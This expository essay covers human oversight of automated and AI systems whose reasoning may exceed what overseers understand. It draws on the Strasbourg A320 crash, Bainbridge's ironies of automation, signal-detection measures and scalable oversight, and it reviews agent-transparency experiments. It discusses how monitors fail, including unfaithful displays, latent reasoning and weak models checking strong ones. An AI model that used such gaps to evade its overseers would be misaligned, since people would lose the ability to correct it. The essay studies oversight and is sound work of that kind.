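# Observability and transparency principles when AI reasoning exceeds human comprehension

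## The observability principle and what it assumes about the overseer

In cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as one working system, observability is the degree to which a person can see what a machine is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the task. Researchers in this field hold that a person can supervise a machine well only if they can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Cockpit instruments, the planning screens of unmanned vehicles and the practice of reading what an AI model writes while it works on a problem are all based on this idea.

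The overseer is whoever must accept, reject or correct what the machine does, usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI model. The observability principle developed around jobs that people already knew how to do, such as flying an aircraft or running a boiler. An overseer who could see an error in such a job could generally recognise it as an error. AI systems now outperform their overseers at a growing number of tasks, and for those tasks it is unclear whether a better view of the machine gives the overseer more control.

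### The accident near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter from Lyon to Strasbourg descended into a mountain on its approach. The crew could see nothing outside in the dark. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died.

The pilots had left the descent to the autopilot. To command a descent, an A320 pilot turned a knob, and the chosen number appeared in a small window. Depending on the mode, that number meant either an angle in degrees or a rate in hundreds of feet per minute. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an FAA account of the accident, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

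The captain had briefed an approach angle of 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed is a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The French Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) concludes that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in the mode that treats the number entered as a rate of descent rather than an angle. Why it was in that mode remained uncertain. The Commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) rates a misunderstanding over the mode, or a mistake in setting the number, as "quite probable", and a fault in the panel as "very improbable".

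Any airline pilot who knew that the aircraft was losing 3,300 feet per minute at that point would have known that something was badly wrong. The captain's record supports this. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) says that seven weeks before the accident he was flying another A320 when its rate of descent grew to 5,000 feet per minute, and he overrode the autopilot and flattened the descent. On the night of the accident he did not intervene, and the investigators could explain this only by supposing that he did not know the rate, so in that sense the crew lacked information rather than competence.

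The contrast needs some qualification, because the Commission also blamed poor communication between the pilots, the absence of height checks that the procedure required, and a sudden burst of work that drew both men's attention to the aircraft's sideways position. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. Both pilots were new to the type, with 162 and 61 hours on it.

The information was available on the flight deck. Small letters beside the number showed the mode, and another indicator on the main flight display repeated it. The vertical speed indicator should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact and stayed amber. But its needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that point a pilot had to read two digits at the end of the scale. The main flight display showed the commanded heading, altitude and speed, but not the commanded descent value. Twenty-eight seconds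 before impact, the captain noticed that the aircraft was gaining speed and extended the airbrakes without asking why it was accelerating.

The Commission used "warning potential" to mean how well a piece of information gets noticed by a pilot whose attention is elsewhere or who has misunderstood the situation. The instruments had little warning potential, but the investigators wrote that they could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the layout and the accident. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) proposed putting the commanded value on the main flight display and writing it in units that nobody could confuse. Later displays show a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

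### Observability and directability

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argues that many human-machine teams work only because the people in them are resourceful enough to cope with machines that do not communicate or cooperate, even though people traditionally blame human error when such teams perform badly. The paper asks designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means that a user can see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the current state of the process. Directability means that the overseer can redirect the machine fluently on recognising a need to intervene.

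By this definition, data adds observability only if the user can connect it with the task in the time available. The Strasbourg crew had the mode letters, the amber digits, the nose-down attitude, the rising speed, the falling altimeter and the published heights for each distance from the beacon. These were all data about one fact, but neither pilot put them together. Another small indicator in the same style would have added data and probably changed nothing. The two extra zeros in "-3300" add no data to a window that already shows the mode, but they add observability because they spare the pilot a step of decoding.

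The principle extends naturally to more capable machines. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that the more intelligent a technological system becomes, the more it needs the skills of working with people. They note that newer airliners usually require longer pilot training than older ones, and they cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported handling a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Researchers studying military vehicles have developed the same idea into a model of agent transparency, which means showing operators a machine agent's plans, reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty.

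The European Union's AI Act also adopts the principle for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification. *Article 13* (European Commission, consolidated text) requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that the people assigned to oversee them be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this provision. Neither article applies yet. Under the 2026 amending regulation (EUR-Lex), both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act,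 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Observability and directability are both recognisable in these provisions, as is the assumption that a person with the right tools and information will be able to interpret the output correctly.

### Bainbridge's objection

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had questioned that assumption two decades before Christoffersen and Woods wrote. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process industries such as chemical plants, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to watch them. She observed that designers regarded operators as unreliable, yet left them to supervise the machines that had replaced them.

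Bainbridge argued that if engineers can fully specify the decisions in a process, a computer can make them faster than a person can, weighing more factors against more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions seem "acceptable". But the engineers may have brought in the computer precisely because human judgement was inadequate to the task. Bainbridge asked which decision should then prevail when the operator and the computer disagree, since the operator's only standard is the human judgement that the computer has already surpassed. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

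She did see one solution. If a person must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even where other methods would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace back through the decision sequence to find where the disagreement begins. A plant that adopts this solution gives up some of the performance it bought the computer for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the monitoring problem more than forty years later and keeps her definition of an irony as a solution that expands the problem it was meant to solve.

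The strength of Bainbridge's objection depends on why the machine has the job. Many machines replace people because they are cheaper, steadier or never tired, and their overseers could still do the work, given time. For these machines, such as an autopilot holding a descent, the objection concerns speed and attention, and better displays can help an overseer who is too slow or too distracted. The objection is much stronger when the machine has the job because its judgement is better than any available person's, since it is much less clear how better displays would help an overseer with worse judgement than the machine.

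An overseer who is less capable than the machine can still catch gross failures by judging whether its decisions are "acceptable". Such failures include an output of the wrong type or a quantity four times too large. Similarly, a person who could never fly as precisely as an autopilot can still recognise a descent into a mountain. But the overseer will miss errors that look like good decisions to someone of their ability, and these are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining errors as the machine improves.

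### Four conditions for a useful display

Together, the accident and the objection imply that a display can support oversight only if it meets four conditions. The display must be faithful, and the overseer must be able to follow it, tell good from bad in what it shows, and act in time.

A display is faithful when it reflects the process that produced the machine's behaviour. The Strasbourg inquiry found an unfaithful display on a different A320. A faulty memory chip in the control panel had three times corrupted the pilot's chosen value on its way to the autopilot, so the aircraft settled at a vertical speed nobody had selected while the panel still showed the correct selection. The Commission estimated that this fault occurred about once in a million flying hours and thought it a very unlikely cause of the crash. It also judged that, of the scenarios it took seriously, this one would have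 been the hardest for the crew to notice. An unfaithful display can be worse than none because it gives an attentive overseer a reason to stop looking.

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a piece of reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right. It depends on the reader as well as the display. The digits "-33", for example, were legible to the engineers who chose the format. Legibility can also conflict with faithfulness. A complete record of a complicated process may be too much for anyone to follow, while a short, clear summary may leave out the part that mattered.

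An overseer can follow a display without being able to judge it. A patient can follow every sentence of a surgeon's explanation of why an operation is necessary and still be unable to tell whether it is the right operation. Similarly, if the computer slows down and lays out its reasoning in plain language, Bainbridge's operator can trace its decisions, but he cannot tell whether they are bad unless he has a standard of his own to judge each step against. The observability principle assumes that the overseer has such a standard. The assumption held at Strasbourg, where the pilots would have recognized the bad rate of descent had they noticed it.

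An overseer who sees the fault and judges it correctly still needs directability, which requires a control that works and enough time to use it. The A320's crew could have overridden the autopilot at any point in the descent, which lasted about a minute. Bainbridge sorted industrial processes by how quickly their failures develop. An operator may have time to work out what is happening if a failure develops over several minutes, but a failure that develops in seconds requires a reliable automatic response. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When an AI system gives advice or writes software, the time to intervene lasts until somebody acts on the advice or runs the program.

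These conditions describe what an overseer could do, but a real overseer may do less. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. One classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

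### How comprehension fails

An overseer may fail to understand what a machine shows for several different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

The machine may produce material faster than anyone can read it, even if each item is understandable by itself. A large plant has so many control loops that no operator can find the faulty one quickly without alarms, but Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help". The usual remedies are more readers, more time, sampling, and software that sorts or summarises. Sampling and software work as long as they keep what the overseer needs to see, which someone also has to check.

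A different problem arises when the overseer lacks the concepts needed to understand the material. The material may be short, but more time with it does not help. Bainbridge mentions batch processes, in which temperatures and pressures must follow a particular course over time. An operator who does not know the correct course learns little from the current values. The Strasbourg investigators cited an estimate that pilots need some 800 flying hours on a new-generation aircraft before they form a clear idea of the extent and limits of their knowledge of it. The captain had about a fifth of that. Training can supply missing concepts when somebody already has them to teach. When the machine has found a regularity that no person has yet named, someone has to develop the concept before it can be taught.

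The last possibility is that the machine never put its reasoning into words. Bainbridge's computers followed rules that engineers had written, so a readable account of the process existed even if nobody could keep up with it. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, learns its behaviour from data and carries it out through long chains of arithmetic on internal numbers. Some models also write a chain of thought, which is text they produce for themselves before they answer or act. Reasoning that stays in the internal numbers is called latent reasoning, and even a diligent expert will not find it in the text. Researchers can try to read the numbers directly or train the model to write more down. If they train it to write more, they have to ask whether the text is faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

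A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another. For example, a summary helps a reader who has too much to read, but a reader who lacks the necessary concepts can't judge the summary any better than the original, and may well find the summary more convincing.

### Telling right from wrong, as distinct from accepting

A display helps an overseer when it improves discrimination, which is how well the overseer separates right outputs from wrong ones. The rate at which people accept a machine's output is easy to measure but misleading, because a display that makes the machine's work look orderly and well reasoned will often raise that rate whether or not the work is right.

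In a hypothetical case, Ines and Tom each review the same 100 answers from an AI system, half of them wrong, without knowing which. Each accepts 25 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. They then review another 100, again half of them wrong, but this time the system shows its reasoning beside each answer. Ines finds the reasoning reassuring and accepts more of both the right and the wrong answers. Tom uses it to recognise the kind of right answers he used to reject.

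| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | d′ | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, without the reasoning | 25 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 65 |
| Ines, with the reasoning | 40 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 65 |
| Tom, with the reasoning | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 80 |

The hit rate is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. An experimenter who looked only at right answers would see both reviewers' hit rates rise from 50 to 80 per cent and would report that the display had worked equally well for both. But the reviewers differ on wrong answers, of which Ines now accepts 25, up from 10.

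The measure d′ (read "d-prime") combines the two rates. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's sensitivity from the person's willingness to say yes. The theory supposes that every answer gives the overseer some impression of soundness, and that the overseer accepts an answer when the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions vary, so both right and wrong answers produce a spread of them, which the theory in its simplest form takes to be two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

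d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. At the start both reviewers have d′ = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84. When they can see the reasoning, Ines's d′ is still 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, while Tom's rises to 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. In the terms of the theory, Ines has only lowered her threshold, whereas Tom's two curves have moved farther apart. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, whatever that rate is, has a d′ of zero and does no better than chance at telling them apart.

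The share of correct decisions leads to the same conclusion in this example only because half the answers are wrong. Suppose Ines and Tom keep the rates in the table but review 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. Without the reasoning, each makes 515 correct decisions. With it, Ines makes 785, which seems like a large improvement, but she is no better than before at telling right from wrong. Her score rises because she accepts more answers from a machine that is usually right. Tom makes 800 correct decisions with the reasoning, and someone who accepted everything unread would make 950. Ines and Tom differ only on the 50 wrong answers, of which she accepts 25 and he accepts 10, and if accepting one of those could crash an aircraft, that difference matters far more than anything else in the comparison.

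d′ depends on the assumption about the two curves, becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, and is only a rough estimate when calculated from a few dozen answers. It also requires somebody who knows which answers were right. When the work is beyond any available expert, nobody does, so experimenters have to use tasks where they know the answers and the overseers do not.

### Scalable oversight

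Bainbridge's operator could either redo the computer's decision or trust it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let overseers supervise systems that outperform them on a task. These methods are based on the assumption that overseers often have a third option, which is to check the system's solution, because checking a solution can be easier than producing one.

For example, most people need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. But they can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051 in half a minute, without knowing how anyone found the pair. Bainbridge's argument about real-time monitoring does not apply, because the checker does not follow the solver's process. Faithfulness also matters less, because the multiplication would confirm the answer even if the solver's account of how it found the numbers were entirely false.

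Solutions of this sort are checkable, meaning that a weaker checker can be convinced of correct ones but not of wrong ones. This requires both a high hit rate and a low false-acceptance rate, the two rates shown in the table. Ines's hit rate has risen, but so has her false-acceptance rate.

How much easier it is to check work than to produce it depends on the task. A completed crossword or a route through a maze is easy to check. Confirming that a long program has no faults is harder, because a fault could be anywhere and the checker may have to search as widely as the author did. No one, however skilled, can quickly check claims about a policy's effects in twenty years or a drug's safety over a lifetime. Much of the research is therefore about changing how AI models present their work, for instance by training them to write for a weak checker or by having two of them debate a question in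 front of a human judge.

Many of these methods hand part of the checking to another machine. Bainbridge observed that people are poor at watching for rare faults, so plants must leave the task to automatic alarms, and she asked who would notice when the alarm system itself was not working properly. The same question applies to a weaker AI model that checks a stronger one. Somebody has to know how often the weaker model accepts wrong answers, and for that they need a way to tell which answers are wrong.

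## Experiments on transparent agents that plan for unmanned vehicles

Starting in 2014, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and their partners tested the observability principle on simulated robots. In several of their experiments, a person supervised a software agent that planned for a group of unmanned vehicles, and the researchers varied how much of the agent's planning the person could see. Because the researchers had written the missions and knew which plans were wrong, they could measure how well people distinguished correct plans from wrong ones, as well as how often they accepted the agent's plans.

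### The SAT model

Most of these experiments use the SAT model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model sorts what a display can show about an agent into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 adds the outcomes the agent projects, including the chance of success and how uncertain the projection is.

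The levels mirror Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley separates perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A fighter pilot might see three enemy aircraft, understand from their position what they are trying to do, and judge how likely they are to attack. Each SAT level is meant to support the matching kind of awareness of the agent.

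| Endsley's level | SAT level | Example from a planning agent's display |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1: state, goals, plan | The plan is to search sector A1 |
| Comprehension | 2: reasoning, constraints | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians |
| Projection | 3: projected outcomes | Hawk should arrive first |
| Projection | 3: uncertainty | Nobody knows how long the search will take, and the agent assumes it will be short |

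Unlike the levels of awareness in Endsley's theory, the SAT levels need not each build on the one below. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, points out that nobody had tested this.

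The 2014 report also warns against treating trust as the goal. If an agent is unreliable, an operator who sees more of it should trust it less. Chen and colleagues therefore classify an operator's decisions using signal detection theory, but they add an outcome missing from the usual scheme, in which the operator correctly overrides a wrong machine but then makes a wrong adjustment. This outcome is probably common when the overseer is worse at the job than the machine.

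A model that Lyons published in 2013 covers many of the same topics. In Bhaskara's account, a robot following this model should convey its purpose, its current task, how it analyses information and how it senses its surroundings. Unlike the original SAT model, Lyons's model also includes the robot's understanding of the human, meaning who is responsible for which task and whether the person is tired or distressed. In Lyons's example of why the analysis matters, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors can take over if an enemy has compromised the sensors. But the operator has to learn about the compromised sensors from another source.

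### The IMPACT experiments

IMPACT was a US Department of Defense project to build an agent that recommends plans for mixed teams of unmanned vehicles. To study the display, researchers used a simulated agent that they could easily reconfigure, and they recruited college students as operators. Each student managed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats to defend a base. A simulated commander sent missions, and for each one the student chose between the agent's recommended Plan A and its back-up Plan B. Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions.

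Mercado and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2016. They compared three displays. The first showed the agent's basic plan, the second added its reasoning, and the third added projections and their uncertainty. The reasoning appeared as text and as a wheel in which the size of each wedge showed the weight of a factor such as speed or coverage. See-through wedges or vehicle icons marked uncertainty, and the text could also describe it, for example by stating that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

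Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones. The table shows both as acceptance rates. Its last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from these average rates and the mix of missions.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 45% | 0.8 | 68% |
| With reasoning | 87% | 33% | 1.6 | 80% |
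| With reasoning, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 2.1 | 86% |

Students with the basic display were right only slightly more often than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by choosing Plan A in every mission. With the fullest display, they were right about 86 per cent of the time. They accepted more of the right plans and far fewer of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart.

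The uncertainty information barely changed how often students accepted right plans, but it cut their acceptance of wrong ones from 33 to 19 per cent. If it had simply made students more suspicious of the agent, they would have rejected more right plans too.

Mercado and colleagues also found no significant difference between the displays in response time or in the workload that students reported. Students with the fullest display put more trust in the agent's ability to suggest decisions than those with the basic one. Their trust in its ability to analyse information did not change. The researchers had expected this because the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

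Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a redesigned display. They moved the agent's reasoning to a separate area below the map and tested the effect of showing uncertainty separately. All the students saw the basic plan and the reasoning, some also saw projections, and others saw both projections and uncertainty. Students with the fullest display again made the best decisions, accepting more right plans and rejecting more wrong ones than those who saw only the plan and reasoning.

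This time participants also took longer, presumably because they had more to read. Their reported workload did not rise, but they found the display with uncertainty the least usable of the three. They trusted the agent's suggestions most when the display left out uncertainty, even though they made their best decisions when it was included. An experimenter who measured only trust and usability would have recommended the display with projections but no uncertainty.

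### How participants could know that a plan was wrong

Before each mission, the students in both experiments received four intelligence messages (patrol reports, updates on the vehicles or news from the commander), two of which were relevant to the mission. Whenever Plan A was wrong, it was because the agent had no access to information of this kind, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

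Suppose students have received a message that the commander now cares more about covering the whole search area than about speed, but the agent picks the fastest aircraft. A student with the basic display sees the aircraft and its route, and must work out why the agent chose them. A student who can also see the agent's reasoning finds speed at the top of the list of factors and, having read the message, can spot the conflict at once.

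The more detailed display clearly helped, since students with the basic display had the same messages and still accepted nearly half of the wrong plans. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped students connect what they knew with what the agent had done. Notes on uncertainty may have helped similarly by showing where the agent had filled a gap with an assumption that a message might contradict.

But the students judged the plan by a standard that came from the messages, which every student received, and not from the display. The experiments therefore show that transparency helps overseers who already have what they need to recognise the error, but not how it affects overseers who don't.

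The researchers designed the task this way because they were interested in teams whose members know different things. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that reports having planned around three constraints. An operator who has read an intelligence report tells it to ignore one of them. Without the agent's explanation, the operator might never have realised that an unimportant constraint was making the plan worse. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) likewise lists information that the human has and the machine lacks among the reasons each needs to understand the other. Much military work involves such differences in knowledge, as orders change and reports arrive by radio.

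The students were hardly experts and did not need military experience. A computer could probably compare speeds, fuel and sensor coverage better than they could, but they did not have to beat the agent at those comparisons. The missions were written so that a message the student had read, and the agent had not, determined which plan was right. A student who rejected Plan A had only to take Plan B, which the agent had already prepared. Operators therefore had no real opportunity to override a wrong machine and substitute a mistake of their own, as Chen and colleagues had worried they might.

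In the IMPACT experiments, the agent's errors all came from missing information. An overseer who is less capable than the agent faces a different problem. The agent has every message the overseer has, and more, but it sometimes weighs the information badly, in ways the overseer's judgement isn't good enough to detect. An experiment on that situation would give the agent all the messages and have it make subtle errors in using them.

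### The Autonomous Squad Member

Another series of studies used a simulated robot, the Autonomous Squad Member, that carried supplies for an infantry squad. It chose its own actions, such as going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and displayed icons showing what it was doing and why. These studies tested whether participants understood the robot; participants did not have a plan to accept or reject.

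In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot. Each participant completed the mission with four displays. One showed basic information, and the others added in turn the main motive behind the robot's action, its predictions and its uncertainty. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about the robot's status, reasoning and predictions.

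Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included predictions than when it showed only the basic information and the motive. They were also better at saying what would happen to the robot next. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and the type of display made no difference to their knowledge of the robot's current status. Trust was highest with the display that included predictions but not uncertainty. Workload was the same across displays. The effects were modest: the display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how well people understood the reasoning.

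Oddly, showing the robot's predictions significantly improved people's understanding of its reasoning, but showing its motive alone did not. Perhaps people can more easily see why a robot is taking a detour once they know its estimates of time or fuel use.

An earlier experiment, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found even less. It divided 45 college students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw the surroundings that helped or hindered it, and the third also saw its projected status and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload, and trust rose over the session only in the second group. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The later study was more likely to detect one because every participant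 used every display.

Neither study provides much evidence about oversight. A participant who correctly answers that the robot is going around a hill to save fuel has understood the display, but the questions did not ask whether going around the hill was a good idea. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly even if the robot's plans were bad.

### RoboLeader and the costs of more reasoning

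Studies of RoboLeader, an agent that helps one person manage a convoy, gave more complicated results. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines complacency, people's tendency to go along with a machine that is usually right. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, one of them manned, through a simulated city. When an icon on the map marked a possible hazard ahead, RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the participant accepted it or kept to the original route. The proposals were right 66 per cent of the time. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from their commander at the same time.

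As in the IMPACT experiments, participants had an independent way to catch mistakes. Command told them by message whether the hazard on the map was real, or had cleared so that the original route was now safe.

The researchers gave each group a different amount of RoboLeader's reasoning. One group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. Another also learned the reason, such as dense fog. A third learned the reason and how old the report was, for instance one hour.

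Sixty of the 76 recruits completed the first experiment, in which participants had information about their current route but none about the detour. Participants who saw RoboLeader's reason for proposing the detour accepted fewer wrong proposals than those who saw no reason, and were no more likely to reject right ones. But according to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants who also saw the age of the report performed much like those who saw no reasoning. Both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that saw only the reason, which performed best.

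A report of fog may be out of date after an hour, but it is hard to tell from the report's age whether the fog has lifted. The researchers concluded that this ambiguity encouraged complacency. Someone who can't tell what a detail implies may assume that the agent has already allowed for it. Wright and colleagues did not show that people in their study thought this way, but it would explain why the participants accepted more wrong proposals and trusted the agent more.

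This result complicates efforts to help overseers by showing them more information. The participants could have settled the question by reading the messages from command, yet a single line that they could read but not interpret seems to have been enough to undo the benefit of the explanation. An overseer of a very capable machine would see many such lines, and might have no message from command to check.

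In the second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the detour. This time, access to RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between people mattered more. Participants filled in a questionnaire measuring their potential for complacency. High and low scorers showed no difference in complacent behaviour when RoboLeader gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, low scorers did better than high scorers, mostly because the reasons seemed to make high scorers worse.

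Together, the experiments suggest that explanations are more valuable to operators who know less about the roads. This benefit may not extend to less capable overseers, because even in the first experiment, the participants knew from their messages whether the hazard was real. They lacked some background but had the fact they needed to judge the proposal.

### What the reviews found

Bhaskara reviewed the five studies that, by 2017, had varied an agent's transparency, including those by Mercado, Stowers, Selkowitz and Wright. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance. Showing more than the reasoning helped in some studies and hurt in others. In one route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. The results on trust and usability were inconsistent.

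The results are hard to combine, partly because the studies used similar labels for different things. The level of transparency after reasoning added a projected outcome in one experiment, a statement of uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third. There is no reason to expect these additions to have the same effect, so an average over them would mean little.

Bhaskara also found a gap in the explanation of why transparency works. In theory, a transparent display gives the operator an accurate mental model of the agent, which leads to well-judged trust and so to better decisions. None of the five studies directly measured the operator's mental model. Only the Autonomous Squad Member study measured situation awareness, and it gave operators no decisions to get right. The studies that measured decisions did not measure understanding, so they could not show that operators who understood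 the agent better made better decisions.

The literature remained fairly small. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review covering safety-critical work in general, included 17 controlled experiments.

Chen gave a more favourable summary in 2021, reporting that as transparency increases, operators perform better and judge more accurately when to rely on the agent, without a significant rise in workload. But Chen also noted that the agent's reliability may influence trust more than transparency does, and that projections may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. The evidence about projections came from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. This could happen because a projection is the agent's own estimate of how its plan will turn out, and an agent that has made a bad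 plan may well project success for it. The operator usually cannot check the projection until the mission is over.

Chen also describes a study of participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. How transparency affected their willingness to follow the agent's recommendations depended heavily on their country. The Taiwanese participants, whom the study took to represent a culture concerned with "face", were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that explained nothing.

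### Handlers instead of displays

If a display can't give overseers the standard they need, they might acquire one by working with the machine for a long time. Wood (2026) proposes something like this in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Wood doubts that advanced AI systems will ever be transparent, and argues that people should think of themselves as the handlers of such systems rather than their users. The analogy is to a soldier who works with a combat assault dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind, and needs only a feel for how the dog behaves and for the situations in which it is likely to misbehave.

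Wood mainly argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. We trust other people without seeing their inner workings, and tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what. An explanation may even do harm if it gives the handler a false sense of security and weakens a well-founded suspicion.

Under the proposal, handlers should be present while engineers train the system, learn what data the engineers use and see the mistakes the system makes. They should also try to trick or break it to find its limits for themselves. They would then go with the system into the field, decide when its use is safe and lawful, and help repair and retrain it afterwards. This experience should give them reliable "gut feelings" about the system, which are useful in war because there may be no time to read an explanation. The handler would also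 be clearly responsible for what the system does.

Wood offers this as a sketch and reports no experiment in which handlers outperformed operators with a good display. Wood also acknowledges that a frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in a networked AI system can spread to many weapons at once. Machines fail because of programming errors, poor or poisoned data and electronic attack, and the signs of these failures are nothing like those of fear in an animal. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots, and one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged one. Familiarity alone does not guarantee good predictions. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do.

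The most important limit is that a handler's feel for a system comes from past cases, so it applies only in similar conditions. Wood accepts this, and says a good handler knows that a system may do anything in a novel environment. The approach therefore needs a long track record in conditions close to those of use, and a system that changes little while the record builds up. Military equipment that remains in service for decades might meet these requirements, but they would be much harder to meet with a system that keeps learning in the field or that its developer replaces every few months. Chen lists a related unsolved problem for displays, which is how to tell operators about abilities a system has just acquired.

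The track record must also include the failures. A dog's handler can see whether the dog found the explosives or attacked the wrong person, and the operators in the vehicle experiments could in principle have learned afterwards which plans had failed. A handler can learn from such cases even without understanding how the system works. But some systems produce work that nobody can judge right or wrong, at least for years. The handler of such a system would count its undetected mistakes as successes, and long experience would only make the handler more confident in it.

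## Chess engines whose best moves grandmasters cannot evaluate

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an engine (a program that plays chess) running on a phone can now beat the strongest human players. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so unnoticed failures cannot inflate an engine's record.

Engines also show users an evaluation of each move and the predicted line of play after it. The evaluation is measured roughly in pawns: +1.00 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, and 0.00 means that the game is level. The New Atlantis describes a 2018 broadcast of an engine tournament that promised viewers "a real-time peek into" each program's thinking. In the SAT model's terms, such a display covers the plan and its projected outcome but very little of the reasoning.

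### A move in full view

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studies AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. In one position from the paper, White can capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves the queen to c1, on White's back row. The paper gives AlphaZero's predicted line of play after that move.

A strong player can replay that line, confirm that every move is legal and see where the pieces end up, yet still be unable to say why the queen move is better than the capture. This is hard to judge because a move is only as good as its result against the opponent's best reply, which in turn depends on the best answer to that reply, and so on. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, the next ten moves, five by each side, can be played in about 590 trillion ways. The display shows one of them and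 omits the replies that fail and whatever is wrong with the capture.

The engine's line usually ends long before checkmate. The player must then judge the final position, and may think it is no better for White than the position after the capture. The engine's evaluation contradicts that opinion without any explanation, so the player can follow everything displayed and still have no standard for judging it.

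### Testing a move without understanding it

A player who doubts the queen move can play Black against the engine and try to refute it. Each time a natural reply fails, the player learns something the displayed line didn't show. But losing is weak evidence that the move is good, because the player would probably lose after the capture too.

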